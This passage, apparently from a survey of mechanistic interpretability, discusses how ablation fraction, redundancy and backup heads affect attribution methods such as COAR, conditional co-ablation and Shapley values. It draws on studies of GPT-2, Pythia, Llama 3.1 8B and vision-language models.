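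Heavy ablation can become uninformative when a model has universal heads. Llama 3.1 8B has two in its second layer that are each essential for mathematics. About 4% of runs ablate at least one of them at $\alpha = 2\%$, rising to 19% at $\alpha = 10\%$ and 94% at $\alpha = 75\%$. The model fails in these runs whichever other heads are intact, so the runs reveal very little about the other heads.

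### The case for heavy ablation

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, nevertheless uses $\alpha = 75\%$. The study covers ten models that answer questions about images. They come from four families and have one billion to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For each model, Kim and colleagues kept 200 photographs whose main object it named correctly.

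They first ablated heads one at a time, which revealed little. In 80% of cases in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the output. They suspected that other heads were compensating, and turned to head attribution, their adaptation of COAR.

To ablate a head, they replaced the information it could read from the photograph with averages over 100 other photographs. The head could still read the text of the question. They measured the output as the logit of the correct word minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, rescaled to 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with none ablated. For each photograph, they fitted the scores to 80% of its 10,000 runs, with a penalty on large scores, and tested the predictions on the other 20%.

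The additive scores explained 77% to 92% of the variance, depending on the model, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. These correlations are higher than any in the table of COAR results except GPT-2's at 1%, despite the much heavier ablation. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since an additive fit describes a redundant pair much better under heavy ablation than light.

Kim and colleagues then tested the rankings by counting how many top-ranked heads were needed to reach a faithfulness above 0.8 or a completeness below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads to reach either threshold than one-at-a-time ablation, attention weights or random selection. They repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with ablation fractions from 12.5% to 87.5%. Fractions above 50% needed fewer heads than lower fractions, and the choice among them made little difference.

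The method is expensive. One photograph took about 0.81 GPU-hours with LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 160 GPU-hours for all 200.

### Gentler ablations allow larger fractions

The same value of $\alpha$ can mean very different amounts of damage. When Kim and colleagues ablate every head, the language model can still process the question, but its only visual input is an average image. The heads it needs to produce any text can still function. Setting the entire output of three-quarters of a language model's heads to zero would be far more destructive.

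COAR also works at larger fractions if the ablation is gentler. When Shah and colleagues halved the outputs of the chosen filters in ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them, the ablated model's outputs still correlated strongly with the intact model's at $\alpha = 30\%$. The scores predicted new ablations of this kind with a correlation above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%, and it was still high at 45%.

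But halving the outputs changes what the scores measure. Suppose that each chosen component keeps a share $\gamma$ of its output, and that the model's output is linear in each component's strength when the others are held fixed. The average strength of a component is then $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$, and each score is

$$w_i = (1-\gamma)\,\beta_i\big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big),$$

where $\beta_i(p)$ is, as before, the score under zero ablation when each component is intact with probability $p$. Halving 40% of the components therefore gives the same ranking as zeroing 20% of them. Even halving nearly all of them corresponds to zeroing no more than 50%. Real networks aren't linear in this way, so the correspondence is only approximate, but it suggests that half-strength scaling at 40% does much less to expose redundant components than zero ablation at 40% would, if the model could survive it.

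Mean ablation is gentler in another way, because it leaves a head's average output in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because the practical forms of mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads. A gentler ablation can allow a larger $\alpha$ but make the effects harder to measure.

Bair and colleagues used zero ablation to find five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested those heads with both zero and mean ablation. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The heads clearly matter under either method, but the test does not show whether mean ablation would have selected the same five.

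The value of $\alpha$ also depends on which components the denominator counts. Butler and colleagues ablate about half of the candidate components in each run. In their study of Llama 3.1 8B, the candidates were the 96 heads in three layers, so each run ablated 48 heads, or 4.7% of all the heads in the model.

### Redundancy and the purpose of the ranking

Different behaviours may also need different ablation fractions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found two heads whose joint ablation lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 35 percentage points. Heads like these are easy to detect with a light ablation because the remaining heads do not compensate. In the vision-language models, Kim and colleagues needed many more heads to pass the completeness test than the faithfulness test, especially in larger models, which they take as a sign of redundancy.

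Their tests also somewhat favour heavy ablation. The faithfulness test starts with every head ablated and restores the highest-scoring heads first. If restoring 100 of 1,024 heads is enough to pass, the tested model still has 90% of its heads ablated, which gives an advantage to scores fitted at a similar fraction. The completeness result is stronger evidence for heavy ablation because that test starts from the intact model and ablates only the selected heads.

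If an auditor wants to predict the effect of ablating ten of 1,024 heads, the relevant ablation fraction is $\alpha = 1\%$. Scores fitted at 75% could easily give a worse prediction than scores fitted at 2%. But the scores fitted at 75% may well be better for an auditor who wants to find every head that can carry a piece of information.

### How often two components are ablated together

A regression can estimate the joint effect of two redundant components only from runs that ablate both. With $m$ runs at ablation fraction $\alpha$, there are about $m\alpha^2$ such runs for any given pair. If a pair works only when both components are present, the roughly $m(1-\alpha)^2$ runs that leave both intact are equally important. The table includes the 5,000 runs that ProxySPEX used for each group of three layers, according to Bair and colleagues, and the 200 runs in *See What I See, Know What I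 Think*.

| Method and model | Runs | α | Runs with both ablated | Runs with both intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 10% | 500 | 40,500 |
| COAR, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 5% | 250 | 90,250 |
| COAR, GPT-2 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 125 | about 190,000 |
| Head attribution, vision-language models | 10,000 | 75% | about 5,600 | 625 |
| ProxySPEX, 96 heads of Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 50% | 1,250 | 1,250 |
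| Sparse regression, communicating models | 200 | 5% | 0.5 | about 180 |
| Sparse regression, Llama 3.1 8B (mathematics) | 100 | 2% | 0.04 | 96 |

In the last row, each run ablates about 20 heads and so covers about 190 pairs. All 100 runs cover less than 4% of the possible pairs. Even the largest setting Bair and colleagues tried, 400 masks at 10%, would ablate a given pair together only about four times.

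Heavy ablation has the opposite weakness of rarely leaving every part of a large mechanism intact. At $\alpha = 75\%$, five components that work only as a group are all intact in about ten of 10,000 runs. Head attribution could undervalue a mechanism with many essential parts, even though it has plenty of data on redundant pairs.

One can also calculate which fraction makes a component easiest to detect. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the variation that the fit leaves unexplained, the standard error of a score is about $\sigma/\sqrt{m\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. Suppose that ablating both members of a redundant pair lowers the output by $e$, while ablating either alone does nothing. Each member then scores $\alpha e$, and the ratio of the score to its standard error is

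$$\frac{e}{\sigma}\sqrt{m\,\alpha^3(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is the same at every fraction, this ratio is highest at $\alpha = 75\%$, the fraction Kim and colleagues used. The best fraction is 50% for a component that acts independently and 25% for a member of a pair in which both components are needed.

A poor choice of fraction adds far more runs for some kinds of components than for others. Detecting a redundant pair equally clearly would take about 890 times as many runs at $\alpha = 5\%$ as at 75%. For a pair that works only when both members are intact, 5% takes about 2.5 times as many runs as 25%, and 75% takes nine times as many as 25%. These figures assume that $\sigma$ is constant, but in practice it varies with $\alpha$, and a fraction that breaks the model is useless even if it minimizes the calculated number of runs. Still, the calculation shows that light ablation hinders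 the search for redundant components much more than the search for other kinds.

### Choosing the fraction

A sensible first step is to measure how much of the model can be ablated before it fails the two checks that Shah and colleagues used. An auditor could run 20 random masks at each of five fractions, say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. This takes 100 evaluations, which is negligible beside COAR's 50,000 but would double the number needed for a sparse regression with 100 masks. If the model fails at 5%, a gentler ablation might make larger fractions usable, as might leaving out universal heads once the auditor has identified them.

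Within the range the model tolerates, the choice of ablation fraction depends on what the ranking is for. A ranking meant to predict the effect of ablating a few components should use a fraction close to the one the auditor intends to test. A ranking meant to find components with backups should use the largest fraction that the model and the ablation method allow. The auditor also needs enough runs for the chosen fraction. Ablating each pair of components together about 20 times takes 50,000 runs at 2%, 8,000 at 5%, 500 at 20% and 80 at 50%, though fitting one score per component may require more.

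If there is enough compute for two fits, comparing scores at two ablation fractions is more informative than using one fraction. In the five-component model, raising $\alpha$ from 5% to 20% quadruples the scores of A and B, while the other scores fall slightly or stay the same. A score that rises with $\alpha$ suggests a backup if the change is larger than its standard error. The auditor can add such components to the shortlist even if they rank low at both fractions.

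*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an ablation fraction by training a single ranking for all fractions. Each training step draws a random number $k$ between 1 and $N-1$ and converts the current scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a mask value of 0.7 contributes 70% of its own output and 30% of the output it had on a contrasting prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the same scores are used for every $k$, the components chosen for a set of ten are always among those chosen for a set of twenty.

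The first training update is closely related to the Shapley value. All scores are equal at the start of training, so every component has the same mask value, $k/N$. The update therefore averages slopes along the diagonal from the fully ablated model to the intact one, as the Shapley value does, but it uses slopes of the training loss, and every component is partly ablated. Later updates depart from this average as the scores begin to differ.

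Arora and colleagues report the top result on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Their method scored 5.6 at ranking the connections between components, and the runner-up scored 1.95. It also outperformed every other method they tested at ranking the components themselves.

The benchmark measures the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of the model that stays intact rises from 0.1% to 100%. Half of that range covers models with more than half of their parts intact, so even a random order scores about 0.25. An auditor with time to inspect ten components cares most about the left end of the curve, which contributes very little to the area. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure on a logarithmic scale, which gives small sets more weight.

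Even training over all fractions may rank a redundant component low. The method rewards a ranking for preserving the answer with as few components as possible. If components A and B are redundant, B adds nothing while A is intact, so training may place B far down the list even though B could replace A.

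## How do interactions hide important components?

Trained models do contain components like A and B, either of which can do a job when the other is missing. The best-documented case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing their sentences about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary".

### Name movers, backups and opponents

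The circuit's 26 heads work in stages. Nine heads in the early layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name. Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

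The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which do little in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name movers at once, then looking for heads that noticeably affected the output.

Later studies found self-repair elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensate for the loss of other layers, and called this the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues (2023) showed that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever word the model is about to predict. Ablating a head that promotes the word leaves less to suppress, so the output falls by less than the ablated head contributed. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a few neurons in late layers. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

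Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons and measured the contribution of later parts of the network. For 68 of the 81 parts they tested, the contribution followed a straight line,

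$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the core neurons have the values they take on the opposite statement. In 52 of the 68, the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, so the part contributed more as the core signal weakened. The proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

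On this account, a backup responds to the core signal all the time, and ablation only changes that signal. A partial loss should therefore produce a partial response, which affects how much sampled ablations can reveal.

### Joint and separate effects

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the name movers and their backups depart from additivity. The logit difference between the two names averaged 2.57 on their sentences, and zero ablation lowered it as follows:

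| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects within each group look nearly additive. Ablating both groups together does about twice as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, because each group can largely replace the other. Checking additivity only among the name movers would miss this interaction.

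For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum. We would expect this even in a model with strong redundancy, because only about one in 3,000 random sets of 11 heads out of 144 contains all three name movers, and only one in ten contains at least one name mover and one backup. So near-additivity in small random sets is weak evidence about groups of heads that share a function. Larger random sets may not be additive. Half of the variation in COAR's ResNet-18 experiment was unexplained, which suggests this.

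Gong and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference to find where the repair comes from. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52 and the backups add 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. After the name movers are ablated, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups replace 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads replace 1.16, probably in part because the negative name movers stop lowering the logit difference. An auditor who found all eight backups would therefore have found only about half of the repair.

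To confirm that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In a simplified version of their proof, let $q$ be 1 if the primary components are intact and 0 if they are ablated, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup. The output is

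$$v = q + (1-q)\,b .$$

A third component, $n$, has the same activation as $b$ but does not affect the output. In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$, and ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing. The slope of the output with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$, the same as for $n$. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect is therefore the same for $b$ and $n$. But once the primary components are gone, the output equals $b$, so ablating the backup destroys it.

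This is the earlier "A or B" example, with the primary components as A. Real backups are rarely completely dormant. Ranking heads by their single-ablation effects gave the documented backups a ROC-AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A ROC-AUC of 0.603 means that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60.3% of the time. Ablating single heads in the otherwise intact model therefore gave some information about which heads were backups, but not enough for a good shortlist.

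### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' remedy is to score every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a known primary set $S$. Write $z_M$ for the model's logits after ablating the set $M$. The score of candidate $u$ is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

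Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model. It does not require knowing the right answer. Subtracting the intact effect matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup.

A second proof shows that the change in $u$'s effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions of every order with members of $S$. If $S$ contains two components, for example, the sum includes $u$'s interaction with each of them and the interaction of all three. One measurement gives the total, so there is no need to calculate each term.

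For the 141 heads outside the primary set, the method takes 283 evaluations in addition to the intact baseline. It ranked the backups much higher than scores from the intact model did:

| Score | Needs the primary set? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time ablation | No | 0.603 |
| Gradient estimate adapted from AtP\* | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after ablating the name movers | Yes | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Yes | 0.93 |
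| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |

Co-activation measures how closely the strength of a head's output follows that of the name movers across prompts. It uses only the intact model, but the proof does not rule it out because co-activation compares heads with each other. Its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which heads' substitutes to look for.

A shortlist can miss important components even when the ROC-AUC is high. The top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. None of the backups were in the top eight by the adapted AtP\* score.

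The test is also somewhat circular, because the original labels came from ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of backups using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list of five heads and single ablation scored 0.444, so the original labels do not explain the advantage of conditional co-ablation.

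The main limitation is that the auditor must already know the primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name movers and were at similar depths. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave a ROC-AUC of only 0.40. Adding one irrelevant head to the correct set lowered the figure to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A single name mover was enough for 0.94, so an incomplete set did no harm. Having one or two correct heads therefore matters more than having a full list, but ordinary scores may not identify even those.

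### When name movers look unimportant

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring a head's effect on the same circuit. Noising, a form of one-at-a-time ablation, runs the model on the original sentence but gives one head the output it had on a sentence with three unrelated names. Denoising runs the model on the three-name sentence and restores one head's output from the original. Noising roughly corresponds to measuring the head's effect in an intact model, and denoising to measuring it in a fully ablated one, although denoising also changes the input.

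Their interaction measure, INT, is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Write $Y$ for the output on the original sentence, $Y'$ for the output on the other one, $Y_M$ for the original run with head $M$ replaced and $Y'_M$ for the other run with head $M$ restored. Then

$$\text{INT} = (Y - Y_M) - (Y'_M - Y').$$

INT would be zero if a head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model. The most important name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), has a denoising effect of 2.58 but a noising effect of only 0.29, so its rank falls from first to 12th. L9H6, another name mover, ranks second by denoising but 142nd out of 144 by noising, where its score is negative. An auditor who ablated one head at a time would conclude that L9H6 suppresses the right answer.

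The two rankings produce quite different shortlists of ten heads:

| Type of head | Number in circuit | Top ten by noising | Top ten by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads that detect the repeated name | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Noising is good at finding the early stages of the circuit. Restoring an early head alone, as denoising does, has no effect because the heads that use its output are still processing a sentence with no repeated name. Denoising finds the name movers because restoring any one of them raises the right name's score. Denoising could therefore supply the primary set for conditional co-ablation, if the auditor can construct suitable pairs of sentences. Neither method finds the negative name movers, which are at the bottom of both rankings.

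### Serial dependence and misclassified backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of a group of heads as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For a pair, it is positive if each head matters more once the other is gone, as with a head and its backup. This sign is opposite to that of the interaction weights $c_R$ used earlier, which redundancy usually made negative.

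The cross-interaction is negative when one head depends on another's output. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head show this serial dependence. Ablating S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating early head L5H5 lowers it by 1.08. Ablating both lowers it by 1.79, less than the 2.30 expected from adding the single effects, because ablating one head leaves less for the other ablation to damage. Adding single effects therefore overstates the joint effect of these heads, whereas it understates the joint effect of the name movers and their backups.

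A head's interaction measure (INT) does not show how it interacts with any particular group of heads. Four of the backups resemble name movers and have a negative INT. The effects of three of them hardly change when the name movers are ablated, although a negative INT might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. L10H2 has an INT close to zero, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 under the same ablation. L11H2 changes most, from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model to raising it by 0.24 without the name movers.

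These results also make it harder to interpret the test of conditional co-ablation, in which all eight documented backups counted as correct answers. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by an arbitrary threshold, and at least three may not be backups by Gong and colleagues' definition. The two studies used different ablations and outputs, so the disagreement might be smaller under identical conditions.

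### Do sampled ablations solve the problem?

COAR and sparse regression use runs in which a primary component and its backup may both be missing, so Gong and colleagues' proof does not apply to them. How much the backup's score benefits depends on the ablation fraction. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one after another and measured the average effect of ablating one more head:

| Name movers already ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
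|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a documented backup | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| Effect of a random head | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The backups respond gradually, much as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. Averaging the effects over the number of name movers that a random mask would ablate gives an estimate of a backup's additive score. The estimate, which assumes that all other heads stay intact, is 0.047 at an ablation fraction of 2%, 0.050 at 10%, 0.072 at 50% and 0.087 at 75%. Sampled ablation at low ablation fractions therefore gives a backup almost the same score as one-at-a-time ablation.

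The runs contain more information than the fitted scores. An analyst who suspects that a certain component is primary can compare every other component's effect in runs with the suspect ablated and in runs with it intact. Components whose effects grow are candidate backups. This applies the idea of conditional co-ablation to existing data, with a standard error for each comparison of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

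where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the variation left unexplained and $m$ is the number of runs. With 50,000 runs at 10%, as in COAR's ResNet-18 experiment, the standard error is about $\sigma/20$, which is small enough to detect a strong backup. With 100 runs at 2%, as in Bair and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it is about $5\sigma$, so the comparison is useless.

Starting with a suspected component also reduces the number of false alarms, because it requires fewer comparisons. With 1,024 heads, checking one suspected head against all the others takes 1,023 comparisons, while checking every pair takes about half a million. ProxySPEX searches for interactions without starting from a suspected component, but it needs many more runs than sparse regression.

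### What Shapley values do with backups

The Shapley value includes a backup's effect both with and without the primary components, so the backup receives credit. For example, we can treat the three name movers as one player and the eight backups as another, with all the other heads intact. Ablating the name movers has an effect of 0.28 if the backups are present and 1.00 if they are already ablated, so the name movers' Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The backups' Shapley value is 0.66. The two values add up to the joint effect of 1.30, whereas the effects of ablating each group alone add up to only 0.58.

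This is a clear improvement for an auditor making a shortlist. But, as with any duplicates, the scores do not show that one group backs up the other, because two independent groups that contributed 0.64 and 0.66 would receive the same scores. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor would have to compare the backups' effect in samples where the name movers were intact with their effect in samples where the name movers were ablated.

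Averaging can also cancel effects with opposite signs. Backup L11H2 has an effect of −0.36 with the name movers intact and +0.24 without them. If the name movers are again one player and everything else stays intact, its Shapley value is −0.06. It could easily rank among the irrelevant heads, even though ablating it has a considerable effect either way.

The same happens on a larger scale with the 118 heads outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all of them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is ablated. If these heads were treated as one player and the circuit as the other, the heads' Shapley value would be only 0.18, the average of 1.44 and −1.08.

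### Interactions in larger models

No study has measured how common strong interactions are across all the behaviours of a large model. The available evidence, from a few tasks, suggests that interactions are widespread but vary in their effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising ranks across all attention heads in several models. For the task with two names, the rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters. For a task that involves identifying years that can follow a given year, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. In these larger models, a head's rank in an otherwise intact model is a weak predictor of its rank in a heavily altered one.

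The choice of replacement values matters at least as much as the choice of model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT depends on how far the replacement moves the head's output, how far the change of sentence moves the rest of the residual stream, and how sharply the later computation curves between these states. When the second sentence only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92, but the noising ranking left all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. Swapping the names removed most of the interactions because it left part of the mechanism undisturbed.

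Artificial test models may also be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions of this kind in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs. A ranking method's success on such models therefore doesn't show that it works when these interactions are present.

Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ablated four heads that copy repeated text, plus ten more chosen by each method. With the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, the total damage was 1.9 to 22 times what it was with ten random heads. But in three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the heads chosen by one-at-a-time ablation did more damage than those chosen by conditional co-ablation. The test shows that functionally related heads matter more than random ones, but it doesn't show that large models often have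 backups that only a conditional search can find.

Researchers can also look for possible interactions in a model's weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared what each head writes to the residual stream with what later heads read from it. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70% to 89% of head pairs were aligned much more or much less closely than chance would predict. Such alignment shows which heads could influence each other but not how much they do on a task, and it leaves far too many pairs to test. Weights are more useful once a primary component is known. Ahmad and colleagues found that alignment with the core neurons predicted how strongly later parts responded to them, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

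The most direct evidence about model size comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, on the two-name task. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to remove about 0.8 of direct contribution to the logit difference. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, which kept those heads from responding.

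| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 0.08 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

In the smallest model, self-repair hid the loss completely. Most of the self-repair came from heads that normally suppress the right name and stopped doing so after the ablation. In the largest model, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output, so ablation showed much better what the ablated heads contributed.

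The 12-billion-parameter model still had backups, since preventing their response increased the damage by 0.30. But Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive backup response in this model, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. If the 0.30 were spread evenly across those 34 heads, each would contribute less than 0.01, which would be hard to detect in any ranking of individual heads. For this task at least, primary heads are easier to find in a larger model, but their backups are harder to find.

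## Do cheap scores pick the components that costlier searches pick?

A set of scores can make a good shortlist if it ranks the right components near the top, even if it predicts the effects of random ablations poorly. In the most direct test of this, Bair and colleagues searched the same 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with greedy selection, one-at-a-time ablation and sparse regression. They then ablated the five heads that each search ranked highest and measured the damage.

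### Damage from five heads

The table gives the fall in percentage points, except for swearing, where it gives the percentage fall in the number of swear words the model produced, relative to the intact model.

| Capability | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | One at a time (1,024) | Sparse regression, one run (100 or 200) | Sparse regression, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 ± 6.8 |
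| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 ± 3.8 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 ± 6.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |

For mathematics, a single run of sparse regression with 100 evaluations matched one-at-a-time ablation, and greedy selection did only seven points better with 51 times as many evaluations. But the averages over three random seeds are lower than the single runs on every task. The single rhyming result of 34.5 cannot be one of the three runs behind the average, because three numbers with a standard deviation of 4.5 cannot include one that is 16 away from their mean. If the single runs won the search for the most damaging settings, their results probably reflect luck as well as good settings.

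Sparse regression's average results were worse than those of one-at-a-time ablation on three of the four tasks. The two searches that take more compute ran only once, so the smaller gaps mean little, but the gap for rhyming is large. Greedy selection found five heads whose ablation lowered rhyming accuracy from 65.5% to about 6%. Ablating the heads that sparse regression picked lowered it to 47% on average. Every method's printed list for rhyming includes the head L0H29, and ablating the top head alone lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, about as much as ablating an average set of five from sparse regression. Sparse regression seems to find the main head for rhyming but miss most of the others that matter.

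The swearing results show that damage is an unreliable measure of a list's quality. L11H2 is at the top of every list, and ablating it alone removed 81.8% of the swear words. But ablating all five heads chosen by one-at-a-time ablation, including L11H2, removed only 59.9%. Either ablating the other four heads restored some of the swearing, or the count is noisy because it comes from only twelve prompts. In both cases, the gap between 59.9% and 85.4% is not evidence that sparse regression chose better heads.

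### Similar damage from different heads

Bair and colleagues also compared the lists themselves. They took the top heads from one-at-a-time ablation as the right answer and measured recall, the share of them that sparse regression also found. The results are averages over three seeds for mathematics:

| Evaluations | Fall in accuracy | Fall as a share of greedy selection's 55.4 | Recall of top two | Recall of top five |
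|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 44.1 ± 10.3 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 52.4 ± 3.9 | 95% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With 300 evaluations, ablating the heads chosen by sparse regression did almost as much damage as ablating those chosen by greedy selection, even though sparse regression missed nearly half of the top five heads from one-at-a-time ablation. This is possible because two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage. Ablating just these two does about 35 points of damage, and in the single run above, the other three heads added only 13. Any list that contains both dominant heads will do well, and many choices of the other three give similar totals.

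The recall figures also show that at least one run with 100 evaluations left a dominant head off its list of five, which is a more serious error. Recall at that budget was 0.33 over three seeds, or five matches out of a possible 15. Both dominant heads are in the top five from one-at-a-time ablation, so there would have been at least six matches if every run had found both. With 200 evaluations there were six matches, just enough for every run to have found both.

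Chance probably determines many of the lower places in the ranking. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant head changes about four of the model's 100 answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The measured effect on accuracy then has a standard deviation of two points, and the largest of 1,000 such effects would be six or seven points. A head whose ablation truly lowers accuracy by five points could easily rank below several irrelevant heads.

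We expect this to affect the searches that take more compute too, and their lists differ considerably. The table shows how many heads, out of five, each pair of lists shares, based on the lists that Bair and colleagues print for Llama 3.1 8B. For sparse regression, we use the lists from balanced masks.

| Task | Greedy and one at a time | Sparse regression and one at a time | Sparse regression and greedy |
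|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Swearing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhyming | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous biology | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Greedy selection begins by ablating every head once, so unless there is a tie, its first choice is the top head from one-at-a-time ablation. An overlap of one between these two searches is therefore no evidence of agreement, and on four of the eight tasks they share only that head. Low recall against one-at-a-time ablation is thus partly due to the standard itself, since greedy selection, a more thorough search, does not reproduce it either. An overlap of one between sparse regression and another search is stronger evidence of agreement, because two random lists of five would share a head only about once in 40 cases.

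Counting single heads may understate how much the searches agree. In all the models that Bair and colleagues tested, small groups of heads share the same keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can find and copy. Three of the five arithmetic heads in Llama 3.2 1B belong to one such group. If two searches picked different heads from the same group, an auditor would still examine nearly the same part of the model.

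### Why mathematics is a favourable case

There is independent evidence that the two dominant heads do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had found, by studying the mechanism, that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second. A calculation needs both numbers, so ablating either head should cause most of the drop that ablating both does. The effects fit this account. Ablating L15H13, the top head from sparse regression, causes a 28-point drop, and ablating both heads causes a drop of about 35. L16H21 ranks first in one-at-a-time ablation, so ablating it alone presumably causes at least as large a drop as ablating L15H13, and the two single effects would add up to well over 35.

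These heads resemble components C and D in the earlier five-component example, which score highly under light ablation. Success on this task therefore provides little evidence about components like A and B, which can replace each other.

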